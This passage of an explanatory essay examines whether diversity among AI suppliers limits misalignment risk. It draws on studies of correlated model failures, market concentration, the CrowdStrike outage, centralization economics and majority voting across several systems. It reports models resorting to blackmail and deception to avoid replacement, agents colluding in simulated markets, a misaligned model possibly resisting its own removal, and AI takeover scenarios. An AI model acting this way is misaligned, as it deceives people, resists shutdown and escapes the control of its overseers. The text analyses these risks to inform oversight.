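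The multiple-choice tests have a related weakness, because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by estimating how often other models chose each wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still failed together more often than expected by chance.

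Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to tell which models were more independent. They took the models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions and compressed them in pairs, as in a zip file, because texts with more patterns in common shrink more when compressed together. After correcting for the mix of characters in the texts, they found that the least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. Whether two models' answers meant similar things made almost no difference, so a buyer who read the answers and found them different could still have bought two models with the same weaknesses. The relationship between compression similarity and shared failure was modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

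A wrong answer about Colombian law is not a misaligned goal, so none of these figures can be applied directly to the example of the ten firms. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes somewhat closer evidence from tests in which researchers placed models in simulated workplaces where harmful tactics would help them reach a goal or avoid being replaced. Models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI all often resorted to tactics such as blackmail and deception. The researchers designed the situations to tempt the models, and models can behave alike for different reasons. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a second developer's model would behave well where the first one's did not.

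Systems that start out independent can also become less so by interacting. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents in simulated markets divided up the goods between them or competed less, without being told to. Each agent was doing what its owner had asked. The invented economy's systems could have learned to cooperate in the same way, and checking each system separately would not reveal it.

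### A few suppliers of models, computers and chips

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of what businesses spent on using AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026). The estimates come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which is based partly on a survey of nearly 400 American business leaders. Menlo has an interest in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic. The table shows Menlo's estimates for spending on direct access to language models, along with the market for renting computers from cloud companies.

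| Market | Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| Language models | OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Language models | Google | 21% | 9% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Cloud computing | Google | 13% | 16% |

The three model developers' combined share rose from 88% to 95%. The share of the cloud market held by its three largest companies barely changed, going from 63% in the third quarter of 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025) to about 61% a year later (TelecomTV, *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX added some competition by entering the cloud top ten for the first time (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026), but Anthropic already leads in models.

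AI chips are probably the most concentrated of the three markets. Nvidia designs most of them, although Google now sells its own to other data-centre operators. Both companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest patterns.

Shares of spending can make firms look more alike than they are. Open-weight models handled 19% of the text that American businesses ran through AI in September 2026 but received only 4% of the spending, because they are much cheaper. Even among open-weight models, one Chinese developer, Moonshot, received 61% of the spending.

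Many firms also buy AI from more than one developer. Big Technology cites data from the payments company Ramp, which found that 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. So at least 28.5% paid both, more than half of those that paid for any AI. These firms may use the two for different jobs, but they do have a contract and some experience with a second supplier.

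A few customers also account for most of the spending. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, while the median firm spends about $16 per employee a month. Most firms could probably still give up AI without much difficulty. But the heavy users are mainly technology, finance and technical services companies, and many of them provide services that other firms depend on.

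### One fault at thousands of firms

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Its software runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can stop the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Airlines grounded flights, and hospitals postponed operations. These organizations had separate owners, managers and budgets, but their computers crashed on the same morning because they all ran CrowdStrike's software.

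CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many of the computers could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Mac and Linux computers kept working because the faulty update was only for Windows. An organization that used a mixture of systems could continue part of its work.

A misaligned model would be much harder to notice than a crash, but the outage shows how quickly a common supplier can reach computers at thousands of organizations. A provider that discovered a dangerous flaw in its hosted model could withdraw the model from every customer at least as quickly. The removal could start in a few offices and would not need the agreement of eight thousand boards.

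Concentration among AI developers makes misalignment spread further but also makes it easier to stop. If only the largest developer's model were misaligned, it might affect more than half of the market, and rivals would have to roughly double their output to take over the work. That would be difficult, but trustworthy replacements would exist. If all three leading developers' models shared the flaw, officials might need to contact only three companies to stop most hosted models, but firms would then have to do the work themselves.

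Cloud and chip companies offer other places to intervene. A cloud company could refuse to run a model that its developer would not withdraw, though the developer might move it to another cloud. Cutting off the supply of new chips would work more slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. It would mainly stop misaligned systems from expanding.

The few companies that provide the models could start removing a misaligned one only if they were willing to act and still under human control. Shutting down the model could cost its provider most of its income. If the model also wrote the provider's software and guarded its networks, removal would have to start at the company the model had most reason to protect. A government with the legal power could order the provider to shut the model down, but might find that nobody at the company could carry out the order.

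### Would the economy stay pluralistic?

Advanced AI could change how many independent firms there are. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what particular customers will want tomorrow but cannot pass all of that on to a ministry. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection by turning more local knowledge into data that a firm can send to its headquarters, and by letting headquarters process far more data.

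They use a simple model of a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain. Managers work harder at learning what their customers want if they own their cafés, because they keep some of the benefit even if they fall out with the chain. Headquarters can create extra value by coordinating the cafés. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, local ownership is better. Once it can, central ownership is certain to be better with two managers if

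λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could still achieve alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership does better whenever λ is greater than 1.6.

With more cafés, the result also depends on how many headquarters can keep track of. For *N* similar cafés, of which it can handle *K*, the condition becomes

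λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafés with the same α of 0.2, λ would have to exceed about 12 to meet the condition if headquarters could handle only ten of them. The threshold would fall to 2.4 if AI let headquarters handle 50, and to 1.2 if it could handle all 100. Central ownership might also win below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

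In an early example of this kind of control, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters in the 1980s to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this rise came before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

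Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. People may still be better at handling rare situations and reading faces. Some decisions can't wait for a signal from a distant computer. Competition law can block mergers, and people may insist on human judges and pilots. They expect the technical exceptions to shrink as AI improves, which would leave law and public preference as the main protections.

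A more centralized economy could still have several large firms, so this argument does not support centralizing as far as Arvenia does. If the eight thousand firms in the invented economy merged into eighty, fewer boards would have to agree to remove AI. But each firm would have more money to resist removal, and there would be fewer places where staff still knew how to work without AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) go further in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arguing that an AI takeover would itself push towards centralized decisions. A human expert's ability stays in one brain, whereas a developer can copy the best AI system onto every available computer. Even if several very powerful systems appeared at about the same time, small differences could grow as the better ones gained more computers and improved themselves. They think one system might eventually dominate. They also expect a takeover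 to be irreversible because AI abilities grow so much faster than human ones.

This is an expectation, not a result of their mathematical model, which compares the benefits of growth with the risk of extinction. It also depends on a leader staying ahead. Google lost more than half of its share of business spending on language models in one year, by Menlo's figures, which suggests that a leader can lose a strong position quickly while people are still free to choose. A takeover would end that freedom. Growiec and Prettner add that a lasting balance between several powerful AI systems would also be bad for people, who could lose influence and resources to all of them.

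If they are right about the direction, the best chance to use one developer's AI against another's would come early, before one system had absorbed or defeated the rest.

### A state that buys from several suppliers

A state with a single chain of command can also use several AI systems. Arvenia's government could have bought three and acted only on decisions that at least two of them supported. The Pentagon similarly now uses several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

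Engineers tried something similar with software long before modern AI. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers each wrote a version of a missile-defence program, and their versions failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems from several companies. They ran 48 programs that had passed an initial screening on a million test cases each.

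Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

The same calculation works for misalignment, using the invented numbers from the ten firms. Suppose each of Arvenia's three systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and two misaligned systems can outvote the third. If the chances are independent, the risk of a misaligned majority is 2.8%. If half of each system's risk comes from a flaw they all share, it is 5.8%. That is about twice the risk with independent systems, but still lower than the 10% risk of relying on one system.

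Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the instructions that were hard or ambiguous. This would be a serious problem for Arvenia, whose original system went wrong because its developers trained it to keep measured disorder low. Three developers given the same target might each produce a system that treated its own replacement as disorder. The government would need to vary the target as well as the developer.

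In some ways, a single government is better placed than a market to keep AI systems independent of one another. It can see all its contracts at once, so it can require different developers, cloud providers and training methods, and it can choose a slightly less accurate model because that model fails in different ways. A single firm has little reason to do the same, since most of the benefit would go to others. Eight thousand firms that each bought the best model available could therefore have less variety among their AI systems than one careful ministry.

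But the variety would last only as long as the government wanted it. A president who thought three systems were too expensive or disagreed too often could replace them with one by order, and the systems might learn to vote together even before that. In the economy, nobody has the authority to cancel every firm's choice of supplier at once, although the firms might gradually settle on the same supplier by themselves.
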